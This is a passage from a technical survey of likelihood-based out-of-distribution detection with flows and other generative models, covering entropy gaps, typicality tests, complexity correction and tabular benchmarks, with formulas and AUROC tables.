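With Gaussians, both terms can be worked out exactly. Suppose P and Q have d independent features, with standard deviation σ_P for every feature of P and σ_Q for every feature of Q, and that their means are a distance D apart. For a perfect model, Kim and colleagues derive

gap = ½ [D²/σ_P² + d (σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1)]

The first term is the penalty for Q being off-centre. The second term is negative when Q is narrower than P, because narrower data lie closer to the peak.

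With standard deviations of 1 for P and 0.8 for Q, and a squared mean difference of 4, the gap is 2 − 0.18d.

| Features | H(P) − H(Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | 2.22 | +1.10 |
| 11 | 2.45 | 2.47 | +0.02 |
| 100 | 22.31 | 6.31 | −16.00 |

The gap changes sign just above 11 features. AUROC is about 0.68 with 5 features and about 0.03 with 100, although the model is perfect in both cases. If the model instead learns the narrow distribution and the wide one is OOD, the gap is positive for any number of features and reaches 31.25 at 100. This matches the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

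The change of sign depends on holding the total shift at 4 while adding features. Each new feature is then narrower under Q, but the means move no further apart. If every feature shifts by the same amount δ instead, D² grows with d and the gap becomes

gap = ½ d (δ² − 0.36)

When δ is above 0.6, the averages are not reversed for any number of features, and adding features widens the gap. With δ = 0.7, for example, the gap is 0.3 with 5 features and 6.5 with 100. When δ is below 0.6, the averages are reversed even with a single feature, and adding more changes only the size of the gap.

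The variance explanation from Nalisnick and colleagues is a local version of the same calculation. It approximates the log density near a single point by its value, slope and curvature there. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is then roughly half the curvature times the difference in their variances, summed over the pixels. Curvature is negative near a peak, so the dataset with the smaller variance scores higher. The approximation is exact for a Gaussian, where it gives the formula above. It is crude for photographs, because one quadratic curve cannot describe a density with many separate peaks. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, also object that the analysis treats the two parts of a flow's likelihood, the Gaussian density and the volume term, as if they were similar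 across datasets, when both differed considerably in their measurements.

### Compressed size as a measure of simplicity

Entropy is a property of a distribution, but a detector has to judge one image at a time. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its losslessly compressed size, in bits per dimension. They scored 12 datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by three sets of greyscale images with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, followed by colourful traffic signs and TinyImageNet photographs.

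For models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found a correlation below −0.9 between compressed image size and log-likelihood, whichever compressor they used. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was below −0.75. They note that ranking images by file size alone would detect OOD data about as well or as poorly as the likelihood does. This is striking because the compressors were not trained on CIFAR-10. However, the images ranged from blank squares to pure noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Osada and colleagues found that complexity alone could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA.

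Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they divided random noise images into blocks, replaced each block with its average, and scored the results with the same Glow model. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from 1 to 32 pixels wide. Besides simplifying the images, averaging makes neighbouring pixels equal and cuts the standard deviation of the intensities from about 74 to about 2.3, which leaves almost every image close to mid-grey. The local-structure and variance explanations therefore predict the same result. The complexity measure also depends on local structure, because PNG, one of the compressors, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the errors.

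To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtracted the compressed size L from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p_M(x) − L(x)

A high S marks the input as OOD. A code of length L corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −L, so S compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that such likelihood ratios help because they cancel the entropy of the OOD data. If M is the trained model, R is the general-purpose model and Q is the distribution of the OOD data, the average of log p_M − log p_R over Q is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖M). The table gives AUROCs for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

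| Data compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected score S |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The last row should be 0.5, since the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution sample, and Glow evidently fits them slightly better than new images. Some of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from overfitting.

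The correction can also make detection worse. When Osada and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that plain likelihood separates almost perfectly, the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.081. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, obtained 0.527 on the same pair with Glow but 0.991 with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. The failures may occur because KL(Q‖R) does not cancel in the formula, so if the compressor is much less efficient on photographs than on house numbers, the corrected score makes the photographs look like training data.

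Complexity affects the likelihoods of diffusion models as well as those of flows and PixelCNN. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds this effect in the parts of the diffusion models' likelihood bound that come from low noise levels.

### Where flows place simple images

Osada and colleagues hypothesized that flows map simple images close to the origin of the latent space (the space of the vectors z), where the Gaussian density is highest. They tested this on five flows trained on CIFAR-10, using noise images averaged in blocks and CIFAR-10 photographs that they had either averaged in blocks or covered with noise. Simpler images mapped closer to the origin in all ten combinations of flow and image set. Three of the flows have a volume term that varies between inputs, and in all six combinations involving them, simpler images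 also had a larger volume term, so both parts of the likelihood rose as images became simpler.

SVHN fits this account less well. Its latent vectors have a length of about 55.4, the square root of 3,072, which is also the usual length for CIFAR-10. Osada and colleagues argue that a flow would otherwise place SVHN images further from the origin, and that their simplicity happens to bring them back to the same distance. This part of the account is a conjecture, because nobody can observe where SVHN images would land if they were not simple. The inequality linking complexity to latent position also rests partly on experimental observation, and Osada and colleagues derive it analytically only for data that follow a Gaussian with independent features.

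They fitted a small mixture of Gaussians to two numbers per training image, its compressed size and its latent log density, instead of subtracting complexity. An image can then be flagged as OOD for being too simple or too complex. With Glow and CIFAR-10, their AUROC was at least 0.83 on all 12 OOD sets, while the score from Serrà and colleagues fell to 0.36 on TinyImageNet. Complexity is clearly useful, but its relation to likelihood varies too much for one fixed subtraction to work everywhere.

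### What the dimension theorems establish

Kim and colleagues extend the decomposition to explain why tables, which have fewer features than images, rarely show reversals. Their theorems concern a perfect model, in the limit as M approaches P.

The simplest theorem assumes that the features of P are independent and all follow the same one-feature distribution p. The features of Q all follow another distribution q, but may depend on one another. The log density of P is then a sum of identical terms, so

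gap = d × [KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)]

If the bracket is negative, the gap falls in proportion to the number of features.

A second theorem allows the features to have different distributions but still assumes that the features of P are independent. Feature i contributes KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ) + δᵢ to the gap, where δᵢ = H(qᵢ) − H(pᵢ). KL divergence is never negative, so the gap is at least the sum of the δᵢ, which is at least d times the smallest δᵢ. If the gap is negative, the smallest δᵢ must be negative, and the lower bound of d times the smallest δᵢ falls linearly with d.

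Columns in real data depend on one another, so a third theorem divides the features of P into independent blocks, within which features may depend on each other in any way. If block k has dₖ features and an entropy difference of δₖ, the gap is at least d times the smallest δₖ/dₖ. Adding an independent block lowers this bound further, but adding features to the block with the smallest δₖ/dₖ may not.

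Kim and colleagues need a stronger assumption for AUROC, that every feature would be reversed on its own by at least some margin Δ. The average reversal is then at least dΔ. If the features of Q are also independent and each contributes a limited variance, the variance of the log-likelihood difference grows only in proportion to d. By Chebyshev's inequality, AUROC is then at most a constant divided by d. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 0.8, this limit is about 22/d. The limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for fewer than 22 features, but the actual AUROC is already 0.43 with one feature and falls to about 0.01 with 100.

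The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the one about tables. Their condition, H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P), holds exactly when the gap is negative, so they assume a reversal and describe how severe it could become. They do not show that a reversal is less likely with 10 features than with 3,000.

The gap can also rise while its lower bound falls. Suppose every feature of P has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under Q, the first feature has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of the others has the same standard deviation but a mean shifted by 0.1. The first feature contributes −0.495 to the gap and each of the others +0.005. Going from 1 feature to 50 raises the gap from −0.495 to −0.25, while the lower bound falls from −2.3 to −115. At 100 features the gap is zero, and with more features it is positive, so the order is correct.

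The AUROC result avoids this problem because it limits how well the test can do. But if every feature is reversed on its own, a table with a single column is reversed too. Having few features would then make reversals milder without removing them, and we would expect many tables to have an AUROC slightly below 0.5. Kim and colleagues did not find this.

Higher dimension can also improve detection. If the bracket in the first theorem is positive, the gap grows with d, and AUROC approaches 1 under similar assumptions about the variance. Kim and colleagues found that extracting more components from images improved detection for models trained on SVHN. Fewer features therefore help only when the foreign data are simple enough to cause a reversal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether normal or anomalous rows have the higher entropy in real tables. If anomalies are mostly scattered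 errors, they may well be more varied than normal rows, and extra columns would then tend to help.

Trained flows can also fail in high dimensions for reasons the theorems do not cover. Kim and colleagues trained NICE and RealNVP on 10,000 points from a Gaussian and tested them against another Gaussian with the same entropy but a different mean. A perfect model would always give the correct order, but AUROC generally fell towards 0.5 as the number of features rose. In two of the four NICE settings, it did so from as few as 50 features. For NICE, swapping the two distributions restored an AUROC of 1 in most cases, and the decline did not occur when the networks used hyperbolic tangent units instead of ReLU-like ones. Kim and colleagues do not attribute the failure to dimension alone, and the effect of the units suggests that network design matters.

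### Raising entropy with noise

If low entropy causes the reversal, raising the entropy of the OOD data should undo it. Kim and Yoon trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, AUROC rose steadily as the standard deviation of the noise increased from 0.001 to 0.02. AUROC was close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 intensity levels.

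Their theorem for this case uses the entropy power inequality, which gives a minimum for the entropy of a sum of independent variables. If Q′ is the noisy version of Q and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the gap between P and Q′ is at least

(d/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖M)

The last two terms together are the average negative log-likelihood of the in-distribution data, which Nalisnick and colleagues measured at 3.464 bits per dimension for their CIFAR-10 model. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 has that much entropy by itself. At larger standard deviations, the bound is positive for any Q, which agrees well with the experiment.

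It also means the result is not specific to house numbers. Enough noise would push the likelihood of any images below the CIFAR-10 average, including new photographs of horses, and earlier tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images found this. Noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so the local-structure view predicts the same recovery. The experiment confirms that entropy limits likelihood, but it cannot show that an entropy difference alone caused the original reversal.

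Another test by Kim and Yoon is evidence against such a simple account. They used pure Gaussian noise as the OOD data and varied its strength. The model trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at about the same low strength as the model trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than the model trained on CIFAR-10, although Kim and Yoon regard CelebA and CIFAR-10 as having comparable entropy. They conclude that entropy differences cannot fully explain the pattern and that the KL term, which their theorems do not control, also matters.

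A detector in use has no labels showing which inputs are OOD, so it cannot add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), sets the noise level for each image using a ResNet-152 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. SPEM stores the encoder's embedding of every training image. It then finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image's embedding and the stored ones, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ), and scores the noisy image with the flow. The standard deviation is 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

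In a variant called SPEM-noise, the flow receives pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × (1 − λ) instead of the image. The table compares AUROCs for ResFlow, and its last column uses the encoder's similarity directly as the score.

| Training data / OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
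| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kim and Yoon take the success of pure noise as evidence that entropy, rather than the content of an image, determines the order of likelihoods. The result does show that a flow's likelihood falls reliably as noise gets stronger. But in SPEM-noise, only the strength of the noise carries information about the image, and the encoder sets that strength from similarity. The flow then turns the noise back into a score, which explains why the results almost match those of similarity alone. We learn little from them about how the flow ranks real images.

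Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow contributes anything to SPEM, though they do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. They replaced the encoder's similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised this to 0.816, so the flow added information. However, plain likelihood reaches 0.997 on the same pair, so when the similarity signal was unreliable, the noise that SPEM adds made detection much worse than using the flow's likelihood alone.

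## Is the model wrong, or is density the wrong score?

Out-of-distribution data with low entropy can have higher likelihood than the training data even under a perfect model, but only if the true distribution gives it some density. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some argue that density is a misleading score in high dimensions, so even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 photographs might assign higher density to images of house numbers. Others argue that house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and that their high likelihood comes from errors in the model.

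### The typical set

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, but samples almost never fall near it. Their distance from the centre is about 55.4, the square root of 3,072, and nearly all fall between 53 and 58.

Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Moving out from a distance of 50 to 55 lowers the density by a factor of about e^262. But a thin shell at 55 has about e^293 times the volume of an equally thin shell at 50, so it contains about e^30 times as much probability. Beyond 55.4, the density falls faster than the volume grows.

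In information theory, the typical set is the region that contains nearly all samples. An input belongs to it if the input's negative log density is within a small margin ε of the entropy. For the standard Gaussian with d features, the condition is ½|d − r²| ≤ ε, where r is the distance from the centre, so the typical set is a shell with radius near √d. *SCOPED* (2025), which describes a detector for diffusion models, argues that one reason likelihood fails is that a point can have high density and still lie far from this shell.

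Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that image models behave the same way. In their earlier experiments, a FashionMNIST model assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input they tested, but they never saw the model generate one.

### The typicality test

Their test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

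ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

and flags the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out validation images and take the value that 99% of them stay below. The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged with Glow. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches.

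| Training data / OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Averaging over a batch cancels much of the variation between images and leaves the difference between datasets. A detector that scores one image at a time lacks this advantage. Bomatter and colleagues applied the test to single images with their continuous flow. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.105 for the likelihood, but against CelebA it reached only 0.421. In the comparison with SVHN, the images that the test scored as least typical were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contained both the highest and the lowest likelihoods, so the test scored its extreme images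 as less typical than SVHN's house numbers.

The test cannot detect out-of-distribution data whose average likelihood is close to the training average. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 was closer to the training average than that of CelebA's own test images. Any threshold that flagged CIFAR-10 would therefore also flag the CelebA test images.

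They also tested for the Gaussian shell directly, using the length of the latent vectors. This test flagged only 35% of 25-image SVHN batches with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and no MNIST batches with Glow trained on FashionMNIST. This agrees with Osada and colleagues' finding that SVHN's latent vectors have the usual length. SVHN images therefore don't sit near the centre of the flow's Gaussian, contrary to the simplest version of the typical-set account. The typicality test does better because the likelihood also includes the volume term.

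### High density around images of low dimension

Kamkari and colleagues give another explanation of how a region can have high density but negligible probability. They use local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density extends around a given point.

Their example mixes two Gaussians that are far apart in three dimensions. One contains nearly all the probability and is shaped like a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other has a tiny weight δ and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density is higher at the middle of the thread than at the middle of the sheet when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread is about ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

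This would also explain why the reversal goes in only one direction. A model can give high density to low-dimensional out-of-distribution data while placing almost no probability there. If it gave high density to data of higher dimension than its training set, the region around that data would contain so much probability that the model would generate such images.

Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension for a flow by taking the Jacobian of the map from noise to images and counting its singular values above a cutoff. These correspond to directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. They choose the cutoff so that the average dimension over training images matches a standard estimate from neighbouring images. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is below one threshold or its dimension is below another.

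| Training data / OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, double threshold | Diffusion model, likelihood | Diffusion model, double threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
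| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These AUROCs are optimistic because, for each false alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds, which can only be found with labelled OOD data. The double threshold can therefore hardly score below the likelihood alone, since setting the second threshold low enough disables it. With the flow, dimension alone scored 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.014 for the reverse, so in each case only one of the two thresholds detects the OOD data. The cutoff also matters. With a fixed cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.730.

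Still, a result of 0.936 from dimension alone is good evidence that the flow's density extends in fewer directions around house numbers. This explains how the model can avoid generating them despite giving them high density. Kamkari and colleagues attribute the high density to the local pixel structure that image flows learn.

### No detector works against everything

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these failures to the model. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained the local PixelCNN.) Their argument starts with a limit that applies to every detector, even one that uses the true density.

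A detector gives each input a single score, and many inputs usually share the same score. Let P be the true distribution. If we move some of P's probability between inputs with the same score, keeping the total for each score unchanged, we get a different distribution Q with the same distribution of scores. Every threshold then flags the same share of inputs from P and Q, so AUROC is 0.5. This works for any detector whose score does not uniquely identify the input.

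For example, if a table has two independent standard Gaussian columns, the likelihood of a row depends only on its distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of the second value wherever the two signs differ makes the signs match in every row, compared with half of the original rows. The distribution of likelihoods stays the same, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test, which uses only the likelihood, can detect the change. A score based on whether the signs match would reach an AUROC of 0.75, but it would fail on some other distribution.

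The trade-off also appears in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test that scored images by how far their classifier features were from the training data. Using only the 32 components that best suited one foreign dataset improved detection of that dataset but significantly worsened detection of two others.

A claim that a detector works therefore has to specify which out-of-distribution data it works on. The proof does not show whether a detector using the true CIFAR-10 density would miss images of house numbers.

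### The case against the typical set

Zhang and colleagues dispute the typical-set account, which requires house numbers to lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, the region where its density is above zero. If the supports overlap, no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly, since some inputs could have come from either.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the unavoidable error can be negligible even when the supports overlap completely. Consider two Gaussians with 3,072 features, the same centre, and standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. Samples from the wider one lie about 55.4 from the centre and samples from the narrower one about 44.3, each with a spread of less than 1, so distance separates them almost perfectly. The wider Gaussian assigns higher likelihood to the narrower one's samples than to its own, so likelihood ranks them in the wrong order, but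 the typicality test flags the narrower one's samples.

Zhang and colleagues also show that when supports overlap, a wrong model can detect out-of-distribution data better than the right one. The best score for separating P from a known Q is the ratio of their densities, so a model proportional to p/q separates them better than the true density p. They treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit new samples worse than the pretrained one (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but separated them from CelebA slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96). This result conflicts with the expectation that detection improves with the model, but it doesn't contradict the typical-set account, which already treats density as the wrong score.

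Their third complaint is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each digit in a sequence of 100 is independently 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 ones. It excludes the sequence of all ones, although that is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 75 ones. Replacing one of those 75-ones sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with more total probability. Both sets are small and contain nearly all the probability, so those properties can't justify choosing the typical set over the other as the test for out-of-distribution data.

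I would be suspicious of 100 ones in a row, most naturally because a stuck machine would produce them. That reason depends on an assumption about where out-of-distribution data come from, which neither density nor the typical set provides.

Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the supports are disjoint. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If the supports are disjoint, every house number has zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and a perfect model would separate the datasets with an AUROC of 1. Zero density stays zero in any coordinates, so the objection that density rankings depend on the choice of coordinates doesn't apply here. They acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint.

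### Good samples from a wrong model

A model can make such errors and still generate good images, because a small enough region of high density produces almost no samples. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which the model also fits held-out data well. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each genuine one, but the held-out log-likelihood falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. If the model instead moves 0.01% of the probability to 100 foreign images, each is still more likely than a genuine one, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001.

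Real image models can give out-of-distribution images higher density with far less probability than this. For a rough estimate, we can treat CIFAR-10 and SVHN as uniform over regions whose sizes match the entropy figures from the 2018 Glow experiments. The SVHN region is then smaller than the CIFAR-10 region by a factor of about 2 to the power 4,322, while the CIFAR-10 model's density is higher there by a factor of about 2 to the power 3,302. SVHN's house numbers would therefore take up about 2 to the power −1,020 of the model's probability. No feasible number of samples would include one, and the loss in held-out likelihood would be far too small to measure.

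The same network can also fit held-out data almost equally well with or without the reversal. Zhang and colleagues used negative training on a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the negative examples, AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

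Kamkari and colleagues agree that the supports are probably disjoint, but they dispute that poor fit causes the reversal. They replaced the in-distribution test images with the model's own samples, for which the model's density is correct by construction, and the reversal remained. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.014 with the flow's samples, even lower than the 0.063 with real photographs.

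Density is clearly the wrong score for the distribution this flow defines. But that distribution includes any errors in the density the flow assigns to house numbers, so we can learn little from the experiment about the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs.

The same experiment also shows that the model fits poorly. A flow trained on MNIST ranked real digits above clothes with an AUROC of 1.000, but the AUROC for its own generated digits against the same clothes was only 0.007. If the model were perfect, real and generated digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods. This kind of mismatch may also explain why the typicality test worked markedly better when Nalisnick and colleagues estimated entropy from training images instead of the model's samples.

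### Looking for patterns in the noise

Bomatter and colleagues tested whether a flow contains information about out-of-distribution images that its likelihood leaves out. A perfect flow turns images from the training distribution into Gaussian noise. The Gaussian density of a latent vector depends only on its length, so two vectors of the same length get the same density even if one looks like random noise and the other forms a checkerboard.

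Signal in the Noise (SITN) treats an image's 3,072 latent values as separate draws from a standard normal distribution and computes two statistics from them. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, measures how far the values depart from a bell curve. The second measures regular patterns by splitting the values into waves and dividing the spread of the waves' power by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher if a few waves dominate. SITN ranks each statistic against its values on held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. It needs no OOD data.

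| Training data / OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

SITN averaged 0.85 on 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. Some out-of-distribution images left strong checkerboard patterns in the noise.

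These results fit both positions, because on either view foreign images lie where the model puts almost no probability. But they do establish that the flow's mapping contains enough information to reject most images of house numbers, and that the likelihood discards much of it. The modest result on CelebA shows that two statistics cannot catch every departure from noise.

SITN's mistakes are evidence of model error. A perfect flow would have turned the CIFAR-10 photographs into ordinary noise, but large patches of plain background remained visible in the noise, both for these photographs and for house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues think the U-Net architecture is the likely cause.

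### A test for batches of table rows

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured both problems on tables. A probabilistic circuit starts with distributions of single columns and repeatedly multiplies them and takes weighted averages to build a joint distribution. Each node of the circuit is a distribution over some of the columns, and the final node gives the likelihood of the whole row.

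Their method records the likelihoods at many of the circuit's nodes, averages them over a batch of rows, and measures how far these averages are from the ones the circuit predicts. The circuit's structure lets these predictions be calculated exactly, so the method needs no held-out data to set its threshold. It currently handles only discrete columns.

The experiments used five tabular datasets, including census records and forest cover data. One class of rows served as in-distribution data and every other class as OOD data, with 500 trials per pair of classes and a target false alarm rate of 5%. The table gives average results, with false alarms measured on real held-out rows.

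| Rows per batch | Detection, many nodes | Detection, likelihood only | False alarms, many nodes | False alarms, likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.542 | 0.086 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.178 | 0.446 |

The method is useless for single rows, where it flags foreign and normal rows about equally often. With 10 rows or more, it detects far more foreign data than the overall likelihood does, although both scores come from the same trained circuit. Much of what the likelihood misses here is therefore due to the score rather than the model.

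False alarm rates reflect how poorly the model fits the data. When Bhumika K and colleagues drew test batches from the circuit itself, the rates stayed near 5% at every batch size. On real rows they rose with batch size, because larger batches expose smaller differences between the circuit and the data. This affected typicality even more than likelihood. The rates were also higher with more features. For batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, the many-node method's false alarm rate was 0.178 with images of 7 by 7 pixels and 0.823 with images of 28 by 28. These errors make normal data look out-of-distribution, so they are not reversals, but they suggest that accurate density estimation is much easier with few features.

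### What each position predicts for tables

On the typical-set view, narrow tables should cause few problems because the region of highest density still holds much of the probability. In a standard Gaussian with two features, 39% of samples lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, compared with only about 0.02% with 10 features. Reversals should appear in wide tables when foreign rows cluster more tightly around the centre than normal rows do, as forged records with near-average values would, and more training data would not prevent them. The intrinsic-dimension account predicts reversals when foreign rows vary in fewer directions, for example because several sensors are stuck.

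If estimation error is the cause, reversals should be most common in tables with many columns and few rows, and should fade as the training set grows. But the argument from disjoint supports is weaker for tables. A fraudulent payment can have the same amount, time and merchant as a legitimate one, so its true density can be above zero.

The kind of anomaly also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that an anomaly may come from a low-density region of the training distribution rather than from a different distribution. Such anomalies are practically defined by their low density, so on either view the simple likelihood test should work well if the model is accurate.

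The clearest way to tell whether the score or the model is at fault is to evaluate the same rows under the exact density and a trained model. If both rank out-of-distribution rows above in-distribution ones, the score is at fault, but if only the trained model does, the model is. Simulated tables allow this comparison because their exact density is known. The Gaussian examples already include both kinds of failure. Samples from a narrow Gaussian score higher than samples from a wider one even under a perfect model of the wider one, while trained NICE and RealNVP models failed on Gaussians that a perfect model would rank correctly.

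Nobody knows the exact density of a real table, but researchers can train on larger and larger samples of its rows. If a model gives anomalous rows higher likelihoods than normal ones, and this reversal fades with more data, that would suggest estimation error. A reversal that persists would be harder to interpret, because an architecture's inductive bias can preserve an error that barely affects held-out likelihood. Researchers also need to compare the model with other detectors, because normal and anomalous rows may overlap too much for any method to separate them. For this reason, Kim and colleagues define a likelihood failure relative to other models that do better.

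## How often likelihood fails on tabular data

The first count of likelihood reversals on tabular data covered only two datasets, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE. Both come from particle physics, and each row belongs to one of two classes, signal or background. Kirichenko and colleagues removed columns with too many recurring values, which left 15 features in HEPMASS and 50 in MINIBOONE. They trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on one class, treated the other class as OOD data, and then swapped the classes. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

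| Table | Trained on background, signal as OOD | Trained on signal, background as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| HEPMASS | 0.838 | 0.707 |
| MINIBOONE | 0.727 | 0.876 |

The class used for training had the higher average likelihood in all four cases, so neither table shows a reversal. The likelihoods still overlap considerably. At an AUROC of 0.707, the OOD row has the higher likelihood in 29% of pairs of one OOD row and one in-distribution row. Kirichenko and colleagues did not run other detectors on these tables, so it is unclear whether likelihood is a poor score here or the two classes are hard to tell apart.

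In their image experiments, RealNVP had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of ten dataset pairs, and Glow failed on the same three. Most of the image pairs were therefore not reversed either, but the reversals were severe, with AUROCs between 0.06 and 0.13.

### The 47 tables of ADBench

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used all 47 tables in ADBench, to avoid the suspicion that they had picked favourable ones, and compared a NICE flow with 13 other detectors. (ADBench also has ten datasets of image and text embeddings, which they analysed separately.)

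For each table, they trained the flow on a random half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. They rescaled each column using its median and interquartile range, which extreme values hardly affect. They left the data unscaled for one competing method, which worked better that way, and kept the scaling from the official code for another.

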